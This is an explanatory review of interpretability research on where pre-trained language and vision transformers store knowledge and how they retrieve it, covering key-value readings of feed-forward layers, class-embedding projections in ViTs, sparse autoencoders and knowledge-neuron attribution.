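# Where pre-trained vision models store knowledge, and how well retrieval of stored knowledge in Transformers is understood

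## What it means for a network to store and retrieve knowledge

A Transformer is a neural network that takes its input as a sequence of small pieces and passes them through a stack of layers of the same design. Large language models are Transformers, and so are many of the systems that classify, describe and generate images. Developers usually pre-train a Transformer before anyone gives it a particular task. They run it on a very large collection of text or images and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, to improve its outputs. The weights stop changing when training ends, so anything the model learned from the data must be in them.

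A model's stored knowledge is information that comes from training, is held in the weights, and is absent from the current input. Retrieval, or recall, is the computation that brings this knowledge into the model's activations (the numbers its layers produce for a particular input), where it can affect the output. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language and multimodal models, calls what the parameters hold implicit memory, which includes facts, common sense and learned associations. Researchers have spent years trying to find where language models store facts and how they retrieve them. They have studied vision models much less, and it is harder to say what counts as a fact in those models.

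### The parts of a Transformer

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so the stream accumulates the contributions of all earlier layers. In the notation of Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, slightly simplified, one block of the network does this:

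$$r^{(\ell+1)} = r^{(\ell)} + \sum_{h} a_h^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

Here $r^{(\ell)}$ is the token's vector on entering block $\ell$, each $a_h$ is the output of one attention head, and $m$ is the output of the feed-forward layer. Because the block only adds these outputs to the vector, researchers can separate the sum into its terms and examine what each component contributed.

An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token it computes a set of weights over the tokens it may draw on, then adds a weighted mixture of their transformed vectors to the stream. The feed-forward layer (also called the MLP) works on one token at a time and consists of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function $f$ between them:

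$$m = f(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

The first matrix computes the activations of hidden units, called neurons. The function $f$ suppresses most weak or negative activations, and the second matrix turns each neuron that remains active into a vector for the residual stream. Many researchers interpret the two matrices as a key–value memory, in which the first detects a pattern and the second supplies the response.

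*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised example using the words "Michael Jordan plays". Directions in the residual stream represent features, which are properties that can be present to varying degrees. An attention head copies the *Michael* feature to the position of "Jordan". There, the first feed-forward matrix responds to the two features together by activating a *Michael Jordan* neuron, and the second matrix adds *plays basketball* and *Chicago Bulls player* to the stream. Another head copies these to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. Real models represent more features than they have neurons, so a feature usually corresponds to a direction spread over many neurons. Beckmann points out that such a direction still has a definite path through the weight matrix.

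### How a vision transformer differs

A vision transformer (ViT) has the same kind of blocks and differs mostly at its input and output. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph's 2024 introduction to the subject, describes the standard design. The model divides an image into non-overlapping square patches, flattens each patch, multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds information about its position. One model that Joseph examines divides an image into 49 patches. The model also adds a class token at the front of the sequence, which corresponds to no part of the image and gathers information from all of it.

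In a ViT, every patch can draw on every other patch, whereas a mask in a language model stops each token from drawing on later ones. Researchers tracing information through a ViT therefore can't assume that it moves from left to right, as they can with text.

The output differs as well. A language model ends in a matrix that scores every word in its vocabulary. A ViT classifier takes the final vector of the class token, $x_{\text{cls}}$, and multiplies it by a matrix $E$ with one row per class:

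$$p = \text{softmax}(E\, x_{\text{cls}})$$

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, call each row of $E$ a class prototype because it encodes the pattern that leads the model to predict that class. The model applies $E$ only to the class token, but they also multiplied the patches' vectors by it. In the last block of one ViT, the correct class scored highest out of a thousand for 61% of patches. That share fell to 0.12% when they removed all attention between patches, so the patch vectors depend on this attention to represent the correct class.

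Pre-trained vision models differ mainly in what their training rewards. A supervised classifier learns from labels. The standard ViT-B/16, for instance, was trained first on a large version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and then on the 1,000-class version. CLIP learns from captions, training an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify an image, a user writes candidate descriptions and picks the one whose vector best matches the image's, so CLIP doesn't need a fixed list of classes.

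Self-supervised encoders, such as DINO and masked autoencoders (MAEs), are trained without labels or captions, so they cannot have learned anybody's name. DINO, like related methods, crops, flips or recolours an image to make several versions and trains the encoder to give them similar vectors. An MAE learns to reconstruct hidden patches of an image.

A text-to-image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from noise and removes it over many steps, guided by a written prompt. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) counts ViTs among the backbones of large generative models, though early versions of Stable Diffusion used a convolutional network with added attention layers. A vision-language model such as LLaVA passes the output of an image encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models*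 (2026) describes BLIP, Qwen-VL and InternVL as the same kind of combination. Both networks in these systems hold knowledge, and a correct answer does not show which one supplied it.

### Storage, retrieval and use

A model can store knowledge in its weights but fail to retrieve it for a given input, or retrieve it and still answer as if it had not. Beckmann uses two terms from the philosophy of belief to distinguish stored knowledge from retrieved knowledge. The association between Michael Jordan and basketball resembles a dispositional belief because it is in the weights whether or not the model is processing anything about him. The association appears in the activations only when his name comes up, and it then resembles an occurrent belief.

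In practice, storage and retrieval are harder to separate than this description suggests. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that a language model in training becomes able to use the same fact on different tasks at different times. It also reports that some sets of weights are necessary and sufficient for a fact in one task format but matter little for the same fact in another. If this is right, where a fact is stored depends partly on how the model is asked for it. The paper notes that restoring a small set of weights can bring back the right answer even when that set doesn't contain the whole fact, because other weights may contribute unnoticed. It covers only well-known relational facts.

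A model may retrieve knowledge without fully using it, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the knowledge is missing. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) cites a similar finding by Liu and others, called "seeing but not believing", in which vision–language models may register the relevant part of an image internally but not make full use of it in the answer. This example concerns information in the picture rather than in the weights.

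"Where" is ambiguous too. A researcher who says that a fact is in layer 10 may mean that a simple readout can recover it from the activations there, that disturbing the layer changes the answer, or that changing the layer's weights rewrites the fact. These three measurements can identify different layers, and the clearest known conflict is between the layers found by tracing and those where editing works best. The answer also depends on the unit of analysis. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so knowledge that looks scattered across neurons may be compact along other directions.

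For images, "where" can also mean a position in the picture, a sense it hardly has for text. *Where To Look?* (2026) compared the image region that a question is about with the visual representations that a vision–language model's answer depends on. The two need not match, so a heat map over an image cannot replace an intervention. The result varied with the model and the method of corrupting the image.

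### What a vision model might be said to know

Most research on stored knowledge in language models uses fact triples, such as (Angela Merkel, mother tongue, German). Triples are convenient because the subject is a few tokens, the relation is a phrase and the attribute is often a single word. Jia and colleagues list this narrow focus among the weaknesses of the research, since a finding about triples may not hold for other kinds of knowledge. The problem is more pressing for vision models, because much of what they learn does not take the form of triples.

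The least contentious example of knowledge stored in a vision model is what a class looks like. A classifier that labels a new photograph "zebra" must hold some information about zebras in its weights, including class prototypes. This is stored knowledge only in a limited sense, however, because the zebra is in the picture and the model only has to match it to what it has stored.

Some models can also infer a scene from a single object, which requires knowledge of where that object usually occurs. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, tested LLaVA and InternVL on 2,392 cases in which the model saw one object, such as a stove, on a grey background and had to choose among eight scenes. The models chose correctly 96% and 97% of the time with the full photograph, and 58.6% and 53.4% of the time with the object alone. Guessing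 among equally likely options would give 12.5%. Accuracy with the object alone rose to about 85% when any scene in which the object occurs counted as correct. The best predictor of success was how exclusively the object belongs to one scene. Nothing in the image of the stove showed a kitchen, so the models had to supply the association. But the language model inside LLaVA was presumably trained on a good deal of text about stoves and kitchens, and the scores don't show how much it contributed compared with the image encoder.

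LLaVA still picked the right scene in 41.8% of the trials in which it misidentified the object, and InternVL did so in 31.0%. The models therefore do not seem to always identify an object, such as a stove, before looking up where it belongs.

The link between an appearance and a name or a particular person comes closest to a fact triple. A face doesn't show its owner's name, so a model that produces the name must have stored it. Joseph proposes a small experiment of this kind as an open problem: add a made-up word to CLIP's text encoder, train it on four to six pictures of one face, and see what changes inside the model.

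A model may also retain particular training images, which is knowledge about individual photographs rather than general knowledge about the world. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues have studied this in self-supervised encoders.

### Computed from the image, or recalled

A language model that outputs "basketball" when given the name "Michael Jordan" has to get the sport from its weights, because the name does not contain it. A photograph contains far more information than a name. If a classifier labels a picture of Jordan "basketball player", the label could come from a stored association with his face or from the ball, the hoop and the vest, and the output would be the same either way.

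Beckmann tries to state this distinction in general terms. Deep learning is usually explained as feature combination, in which edges make up textures, textures make up objects, and the weights specify what to detect. In his example, one layer of a small network detects pieces of an arc, and the next detects a circle by responding when four of these pieces are in the right arrangement. It would be odd to describe this as retrieving information about circles. In feature recall, by contrast, an active input feature scales a stored vector of weights, which activates associated features, so the weights specify what to retrieve.

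The trouble is that both descriptions fit every weight matrix. Take an input vector $x$ and a matrix $W$ with entries $w_{ik}$. The output can be read one column at a time, as

$$y_k = \sum_i x_i w_{ik},$$

in which many inputs jointly determine one output feature. It can equally be read as a sum of rows, $y = \sum_i x_i W_i$, in which each input calls up its own stored row. The numbers are identical. Beckmann concedes the equivalence and offers two ways to live with it. Either the distinction is a matter of which reading is more useful, or some measurable property of trained weights has to separate the cases. For the second option he proposes a connectivity ratio,

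$$CR_k = \frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|},$$

which is close to 1 when a single input feature dominates output $k$ (a sign of recall) and close to 0 when many inputs share the work. Researchers would have to compute it between features, after disentangling these from the neurons, and he has not tried it on a trained model.

The argument covers vision models only in principle. Its two vision examples are an imagined classifier of handwritten digits, in which an active circle feature triggers the outputs 0, 6, 8 and 9, and image and video generators, which turn a few words into a complex output. The generators are the more convincing example, since a short prompt leaves out most of what the finished picture shows. The digit classifier is a doubtful example of recall, because triggering the digits that contain a circle is an ordinary step in recognising a visible digit. The connectivity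 ratio may also count recognition as recall. If one stripe feature dominates the output "zebra", the ratio will indicate recall even though the animal is in full view.

Experiments that control what the image shows can reveal more than the weights alone. In 2023, Vilas and colleagues deleted the patches that depicted the labelled object and kept the background. The share of background patches whose top-ranked class was the object's dropped from 56% to 39%, still far above chance. Something in the weights links the surroundings to the object, although the gap left by the deleted patches may also reveal the object's outline.

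Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, also controlled the training data. They split ImageNet into three sets and trained one encoder on set A and a second, in the same way, on set B. They then took a background-only crop from an image in A, such as a patch of water, and used each encoder to find the pictures in the third set with the most similar vectors. If most of those pictures showed dams, the researchers inferred that the hidden object was a dam. Both encoders did better than chance. The second encoder was not trained on the image, so its successes reflect correlations between objects and backgrounds, since dams, ducks and submarines all tend to appear with water. Where only the first encoder succeeded, the researchers attributed the difference to memorisation of that image.

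An encoder trained with the VICReg method reached nearly 95% accuracy on the 1% of crops with the most confident predictions. After 1,000 passes through the data, the first encoder alone could recover more than 15% of the training images. Up to 5% could be due to chance, which leaves at least 10% memorised in this sense. Some crops even led to the right species of badger, European or American, which the ImageNet labels do not distinguish.

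This is strong evidence that a vision model can supply information missing from its input. However, the comparison isolates knowledge of single images. Correlations are also stored knowledge, and they may be more interesting for understanding how vision models hold general facts. The experiment shows that the information is in the encoder, but not which layers or weights hold it.

### Why the language methods do not carry over directly

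The techniques for language models rely on features of text that images lack, such as a vocabulary shared by input and output. Many language models use the same matrix to turn words into vectors and vectors back into words, so researchers can express in words both what a neuron detects and what it adds. A ViT takes in pixels and outputs classes. Vilas and colleagues could therefore translate the second feed-forward matrix into classes, but they left the meaning of the first to future work.

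Even at the network's output, the vocabulary for describing what an image patch represents is limited. Joseph gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". The thousand ImageNet classes serve as a makeshift vocabulary, but when Joseph forced every patch of one photograph into a class, the centre of a green apple came out as a bagel.

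Interventions used on language models are hard to adapt to images. To find out how a language model recalls a fact, researchers can scramble only the few tokens that name the subject. An object in a photograph covers many patches, and the surrounding patches also pick up information about it. Żukowska and colleagues therefore remove the whole object and use another model to fill in a plausible background. This works for object classes, but it has no obvious equivalent for a fact about the object that the image never showed.

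The answer is also harder to measure in many vision models than in language models. A language study can follow the probability of the word "German" from layer to layer, and a classifier similarly has a score for each class. But a CLIP score depends on which captions the researcher chose to compare, a self-supervised encoder returns only a vector, and a generator returns a picture that someone has to judge. Meehan and colleagues needed a separate set of public images to decode what their encoders held, and their reconstructions also required a separate generative model.

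There are also few collections of visual facts comparable to the lists of triples. ImageNet gives one label per image, so a photograph of a man eating a burrito is labelled "burrito", with no record of his shirt or cutlery. *VKnowU* (2025), a video benchmark that divides visual knowledge into eight dimensions, is one attempt to fill the gap. It tests whole multimodal models by their answers, which again leaves open whether the knowledge is in the visual half or the language half.

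### How large the imbalance is

Researchers have said for several years that vision models receive less interpretability work than language models. In 2023 Vilas and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had projected a ViT's internal states onto its classes, though the technique was already familiar for language models. Joseph wrote in 2024 that interpretability research outside language "lags behind". *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) calls the extension of interpretability to vision transformers "less mature", and attributes this to continuous patches, unmasked attention and computations that are hard to tie to meaningful units. Żukowska and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that methods for tracing connections between components had until then been developed and tested only on language models. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*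 (October 2026) describes the mechanistic study of ViTs as "still emerging".

Such remarks should be discounted somewhat, because they mostly come from introductions and reviews of related work, where every author has a reason to present the field as thin, and none of them rests on a count of papers. By contrast, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* describes research on neurons in vision models as abundant. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), researchers now apply sparse autoencoders (small auxiliary networks that split activations into more interpretable features) widely to CLIP, and have extended causal tracing from language models to vision–language and video models. The dates of first attempts are perhaps better evidence than these general descriptions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) claims to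 be the first application of its method to such models, and Żukowska and colleagues make a similar claim for circuits of connections in ViTs. In both cases, comparable work on language models came earlier.

The lag in tools is thus real in 2026 but shrinking. The lag in research on stored knowledge is wider. Much of the vision work that these authors list examines which features a model represents or which components lead to a classification, and both can be studied when the image contains all the relevant information. In the survey by Jia and colleagues, the chapter on knowledge in the parameters likewise focuses on language models, while the chapter on multimodal systems covers long audio and video inputs and robots.

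## What the weights show when layers are read as memories

The most direct way to look for stored knowledge is to read a model's weights. Most researchers who try this start with the feed-forward layers, which contain about two-thirds of the weights in a standard Transformer and whose formula can be rewritten in a convenient form.

### A feed-forward layer as a sum of memories

A feed-forward layer computes $m = f(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$. Let $k_i$ be column $i$ of the first matrix and $v_i$ be row $i$ of the second. Multiplying $x$ by the first matrix takes its dot product with every column, so neuron $i$ has the activation $f(x \cdot k_i)$. Multiplying these activations by the second matrix scales each row by its neuron's activation and adds up the results. Apart from constant terms, the output is therefore

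$$m = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i .$$

Each key $k_i$ responds to a pattern in the token's vector. The layer adds the paired value $v_i$ to the residual stream in proportion to that response.

Suppose that a very small classifier has a residual stream of three numbers, which stand for stripes, a horse-like shape and the class "zebra". A patch arrives with $x = (2, 1, 0)$: clear stripes, some horse shape and nothing yet about zebras. The function $f$ keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The layer has two neurons:

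| Neuron | Key | $x \cdot k$ | Activation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (stripes and horse shape) | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 2 (horse shape without stripes) | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |

Only neuron 1 fires, so the layer adds $3 \times (0, 0, 1)$ and the stream becomes $(2, 1, 3)$. If the class matrix $E$ has the row $(0, 0, 1)$ for "zebra" and $(0, 1, 0)$ for "horse", the zebra score rises from 0 to 3 while the horse score stays at 1. The probability of "zebra" rises from 27% to 88%.

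Part of this result requires no image. Multiplying $E$ by the value of neuron 1 gives 1 for "zebra" and 0 for "horse", so this neuron promotes "zebra" whenever it fires. The multiplication doesn't show when the neuron fires, because that depends on its key.

In real models the coordinates have no such labels, and thousands of neurons contribute at once. Many recent language models also have a second input matrix, whose output multiplies the activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that a strongly active neuron in these models still responds to a single direction for each sign of its activation, and therefore treats the neuron as two memories with opposite values.

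The rewritten formula is an identity, so it holds for random weights as well as trained ones. Only inspecting a trained model can show whether its keys detect anything recognisable and whether its values represent anything.

### What the first inspection found in a language model

Most later work builds on the inspection in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Others had already noticed that feed-forward layers formally resemble key–value memories, but had not asked what the memories in an ordinary trained Transformer contain. Geva and colleagues sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia text.

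For each of these 160 keys, they computed the activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training data and kept the 25 prefixes that activated the key most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in layers 1 to 9 mostly responded to surface patterns, such as prefixes ending in "substitutes". Higher layers had more keys that responded to topics, such as television shows. Some keys mixed the two. One in layer 5 responded to text about news and also to the word "press", both in "press conference" and in the sense of pressing a button.

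The researchers multiplied each value by the model's output matrix to rank the words of the vocabulary, then checked whether the top-ranked word was the one that actually followed the key's strongest prefix. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, against 0.0004% for random guessing. Many keys and values in the upper layers are therefore related, though even at the peak more than 96% of the memories failed this strict test. The low rate in the early layers could mean that the values there are meaningless as predictions, or that those layers represent information differently and the output matrix decodes it incorrectly.

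A feed-forward layer also seems to combine weak contributions from many memories, unlike a database that returns one record per query. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single memory in it. When a memory's top word did match the layer's, it was often a very common word such as "the".

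The published examples are also not facts in the sense of a triple. For example, one value favours "each" after text such as "when bees and wasps resemble", which is a regularity of English. Geva and colleagues expected their observations to hold for other kinds of Transformer, but left testing this to later work.

### The same reading in image classifiers

In 2023, Vilas and colleagues applied the method to ViTs, using the class matrix $E$ in place of the vocabulary. They tested seven ViT variants, mostly on ImageNet classes, using images with outlines separating the labelled object from the background. They first projected the patches' activations onto the classes, with the following results.

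| Variant | Distinguishing feature | Last-block patches that rank the right class first | Images with at least one such patch | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 32-pixel patches | 60.73% | 95.58% | 81.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 16-pixel patches | 67.04% | 97.45% | 85.69% |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 blocks instead of 12 | 72.58% | 97.12% | 86.00% |
| MIIL | Better labels in pre-training | 78.52% | 95.52% | 86.26% |
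| Refinement | Extra module that aligns tokens with classes | 79.64% | 96.26% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuned on 100 classes | 90.35% | Not given | Not given |
| GAP | Averages the patches instead of using a class token | 52.09% | 98.53% | 84.13% |

The CIFAR-100 variant has the highest share of correct patches, but it ranks only 100 classes, so its score is not directly comparable with the others. In every variant with both figures, more images had at least one correct patch than received the correct label. Vilas and colleagues conclude that misclassified images keep some information about the right class. That is plausible, although an image with dozens of patches has dozens more chances to pass this test than to be classified correctly.

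A patch can rank "zebra" first because of information it received from other patches. Without attention between patches, 0.12% of patches in ViT-B/32 ranked the correct class first, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among a thousand classes. Blocking the patches' access to the class token made no difference. Background patches also help. After the researchers deleted them, the share of correct patches on the object fell from 71.91% to 44.70%.

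They then examined the weights by multiplying $E$ by every value vector, after scaling both to unit length, and recording the best match for each class in each layer. In the deeper blocks, these matches were significantly better than in a network with random weights, which shows that training produced them. The best matches were stronger in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers, whose output matrices are also treated as sets of value vectors.

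Some values group classes in ways a person can understand. One in ViT-B/32 promotes "racket", "tennis ball", "ping-pong ball", "volleyball" and "croquet ball", and another promotes several dark-coated dogs. The groups do not always depend on appearance. A value in ViT-B/16 promotes "boathouse", "paddle", "water buffalo" and "gondola", which have little in common except water. It may link things found in the same setting, which would be closer to general knowledge than to a visual template. But one group of small mammals also includes "catamaran", and the researchers picked these examples by hand.

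#### How feed-forward and attention layers divide the work

Vilas and colleagues also measured what the layers do while processing an image. For each token, they took the five most active keys in a layer and measured how often the paired values had the correct class among their top five classes. In the feed-forward layers, this rate peaked in the blocks just before the last. In the attention layers, it was higher in the early blocks, peaked in the last blocks, and generally reached a higher peak. Together with the comparison of weights, these results suggest that late feed-forward layers make strong updates towards a class, while attention layers make weaker updates in more of the tokens.

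The feed-forward peak comes before the last layer because a standard ViT classifies from the class token, which can collect information from the patches only through attention. The last feed-forward layer updates the patches after the last attention layer, so those updates can't reach the class token.

These late layers also look less composite than those of the language model. In 50% to 70% of cases, the final prediction of the penultimate feed-forward layers matched a prediction of one of their most active memories. However, Geva and colleagues used a stricter criterion and a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens, so the gap may partly be due to differences in measurement.

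The GAP variant, which averages the patches, is an exception to most of this. Its value vectors didn't resemble classes as closely, and it made little use of matching keys and values. The researchers suggest that it may spread each class over many values. It still reached 84.13% accuracy, higher than ViT-B/32. A model can therefore classify images about as well as the others even when its individual value vectors are much harder to match to classes, so failing to find readable values is weak evidence that a layer stores nothing.

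In the other variants, keys and values in the penultimate feed-forward layers agreed more for images classified correctly than for images misclassified. This links the memories to performance only by correlation, because an easily recognised image could produce both strong agreement and a correct label.

#### What the class matrix leaves out

The researchers did not interpret the keys, so the study covers only half of each memory. A value that promotes "zebra" is closer to a label than to a description of the animal, because the information about what a zebra looks like must lie in the paired key and in the layers that prepare its input.

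ImageNet's thousand class names also describe the values only coarsely. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) argues that visual representations are far more complex than classification labels, and proposes using an image generator to turn the representations into pictures. The labels are especially limiting for colour, pose or texture, which have no ImageNet classes.

The projection's advantage over a linear probe, a separate classifier trained to read the class from a layer's activations, is that it helps identify which patches the model's accuracy depends on. In some inner layers of ViT-B/32, probes decoded the class more accurately than the projection did, but their scores did not predict which patches mattered for accuracy. With an importance score built on $E$, up to 60% of the patches ranked lowest could be removed without reducing accuracy. This evidence comes from removing patches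 and observing the result, not from reading the layers alone.

### Whether a neuron is the right unit

The key–value reading assumes that individual neurons are meaningful units to interpret. Many researchers doubt this and instead use sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions and express a model's activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction will represent one thing, even where individual neurons do not.

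Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared feed-forward neurons in language models with sparse autoencoders and with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, classifiers that used a few selected features to detect a concept scored 0.827 with neurons and 0.846 with the autoencoder. In a second test, another language model described each feature in words and then predicted when it would fire, scoring 0.710 for neurons and 0.782 for the autoencoder. Keeping only the ten most active neurons for each input raised the neurons' score on this test to 0.772.

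These results are weaker evidence about neurons than the title suggests, because a network with random weights scored 0.798 and 0.679 on the same two tests. The tests barely separate a trained model from an untrained one, so they are poor evidence that either method has found stored knowledge. In a human check, one of the researchers examined 50 features of each kind without knowing their source, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons and 35 of the autoencoder's features. Geva and colleagues had found a pattern in every key, but they counted anything that three of 25 examples shared.

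The choice of examples also affects how consistent a neuron appears. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as consistent in meaning as those of a transcoder feature. When they sampled from the whole range of activations, the neurons were noticeably less consistent. Labels based on the top 25 inputs may therefore describe a small and unusually consistent part of what a neuron does.

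The two studies report different degrees of overlap between transcoder features and neurons, partly because Shabalin and Piotrowski used a looser threshold and partly because the teams counted different things. Ye and colleagues counted features and could match only 3.2% of them closely to a neuron. They raised the possibility that the rest are artifacts of the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured activity in 13 transcoders and found that features aligned with a single neuron accounted for a large share of it in late layers, and for more than half in the Gemma 3 models. These features are a minority but fire more than ten times as often as the others. They become common only from about halfway through the network, and Ye and colleagues studied a middle layer. Neuron-aligned features were also the only ones that reliably reappeared when training was repeated from a different random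 start.

Individual neurons are poor detectors of narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for detectors of particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron in ordinary dense models almost never did. A fact about one person or place is at least as specific as a two-word phrase, so a search for a single neuron that holds it could well fail even if the layer stores the fact.

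In image encoders, the evidence so far leans towards autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that their features respond more consistently to one kind of image than the original neurons of CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model. The gain can be small; in one comparison, an autoencoder raised the consistency score from 0.48 to between 0.50 and 0.54. The choice of which activations to treat as neurons also matters. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed about a hundred times fewer units to account for a behaviour when they used the hidden units between the layer's two matrices instead of the layer's output coordinates.

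### Visual inputs and keys trained on text

The keys that Vilas and colleagues did not examine are easier to study in a vision–language model because its language half has a vocabulary. In *Prompt the Unseen*, Jung, Yu and Shim (2025) connected a CLIP image encoder to the language model Llama-3.2-3B and trained only the matrix between them, so the language model's feed-forward layers kept the weights learned from text. The researchers asked whether the keys in these layers also sort visual inputs by meaning.

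Each input consisted of an image and the coordinates of a box around one object. About 576 of its roughly 600 tokens came from the image, and the model always had to predict the object's name next. For every input, the researchers recorded the three most active keys in each of the 28 layers. They then took the three object names that most often activated a given key and used a separate text model to measure how similar those names were. In all layers, the names were more similar to each other than three names drawn at random.

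The values became readable later. Up to about layer 15, the words that the active values promoted were no closer to the object's name than those promoted by randomly chosen values. They were clearly closer in the layers after that, until a drop in the final layer. One key in layer 16 responded mostly to boxes labelled "tooth", "lip" and "smile", and its value promoted "teeth", "tooth" and "dental". Jung and colleagues found the same pattern for object names that they had withheld when training the connecting matrix. Those names were new only to the matrix, because both large networks were already trained and their training data could have included the objects.

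The grouping of keys is less convincing than it first appears, because many inputs shared an image. Each test image supplied about eight boxes on average for the names used in training, and inputs from the same image differed only in their coordinates. A key that responds to the whole image would group names of things that appear together, such as "cat", "fur" and "rug", which would also look more related than random names. This explains the matches between values and object names less easily.

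If the result holds, visual information can activate associations that a model learned from text. The association between a tooth and the word "dental" was in the language model before it received any image. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what the image encoder stores, even though the keys and values respond to pictures.

### Possible outputs and actual use

Multiplying a value vector by an output matrix shows what a layer could write if the paired key fired, but not whether the model relies on the result. Later layers may change or cancel it, and the residual stream may already lean towards another answer. In most cases Geva and colleagues examined, the word the stream ranked first before a feed-forward layer remained the model's final choice, even though the layer's own output usually ranked a different word first. They suggest that some layers work mainly by ruling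 out a candidate.

Calling a value vector a fact also requires evidence about its key. A value that promotes "German" would do so whenever its key fired, so it would count as knowledge about Angela Merkel only if the key responded both to her and to the question of language. Work on "knowledge neurons" looks for such cases by scoring each neuron's effect on a particular fact. One theory holds that feed-forward layers select among facts rather than storing them, and a readable value is compatible with either view.

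Intervening on neurons can show that a model relies on them, which reading the weights can't. Arora and colleagues set all but a chosen group of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to their average activation and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb form after a singular or plural subject. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce its behaviour almost completely. That task tests grammar rather than factual recall, but a second task required the model to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as the one from city to state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them.

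For image encoders, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) measured how neurons affect the output through later attention heads. Removing these effects worsened ImageNet classification mainly when the neurons were in fairly late layers. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, which is narrow, but 2% of a set with a thousand equally common classes could still include every image from 20 classes.

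## What happens when neurons and attention heads are scored or removed

The standard version of BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks in a text, has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, and a single fact may depend on only a few of them. Researchers therefore first score the neurons for a particular fact, then switch off the highest-scoring ones and check whether the model still gives the right answer.

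### Scoring neurons for one fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, introduced a scoring method called knowledge attribution. They gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is", followed by a blank, and scored each neuron in four steps:

1. Run the model and record the neuron's activation $\bar{w}_i$ at the position of the blank.
2. Set the neuron to zero and raise it to its recorded value in 20 equal steps. At each step, compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the probability of the correct answer changes with the neuron's activation.
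3. Average the gradients and multiply the result by $\bar{w}_i$.
4. Rank the neurons by this score.

With infinitely small steps, the score is

$$\text{Attr}(w_i) = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)$ is the probability of the correct answer with the neuron held at a fraction $\alpha$ of its recorded value. A single gradient at the full value could miss an important neuron. If the probability of "Dublin" climbs from 0.2 to 0.9 in the first half of the scaling and then levels off, the final gradient is close to zero, but the sum over all steps captures the rise of 0.7.

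When only one neuron is scaled, the integral equals the probability of the correct answer at the neuron's normal value minus the probability at zero. The score therefore estimates how far that probability would fall if a researcher switched off the neuron.

Some high-scoring neurons might respond to the wording of a prompt rather than to the fact. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues phrased each fact in about nine ways on average and kept only neurons that scored highly for most of the phrasings. Across 27,738 facts, they found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. They had adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average lay between two and five, so this number doesn't show that a fact occupies four neurons. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared only 0.09. Some of these neurons may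 therefore represent a relation, such as "capital of", rather than a single fact.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect. The drop from zeroing is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the scores used to choose the neurons already estimate the effect of removing them.

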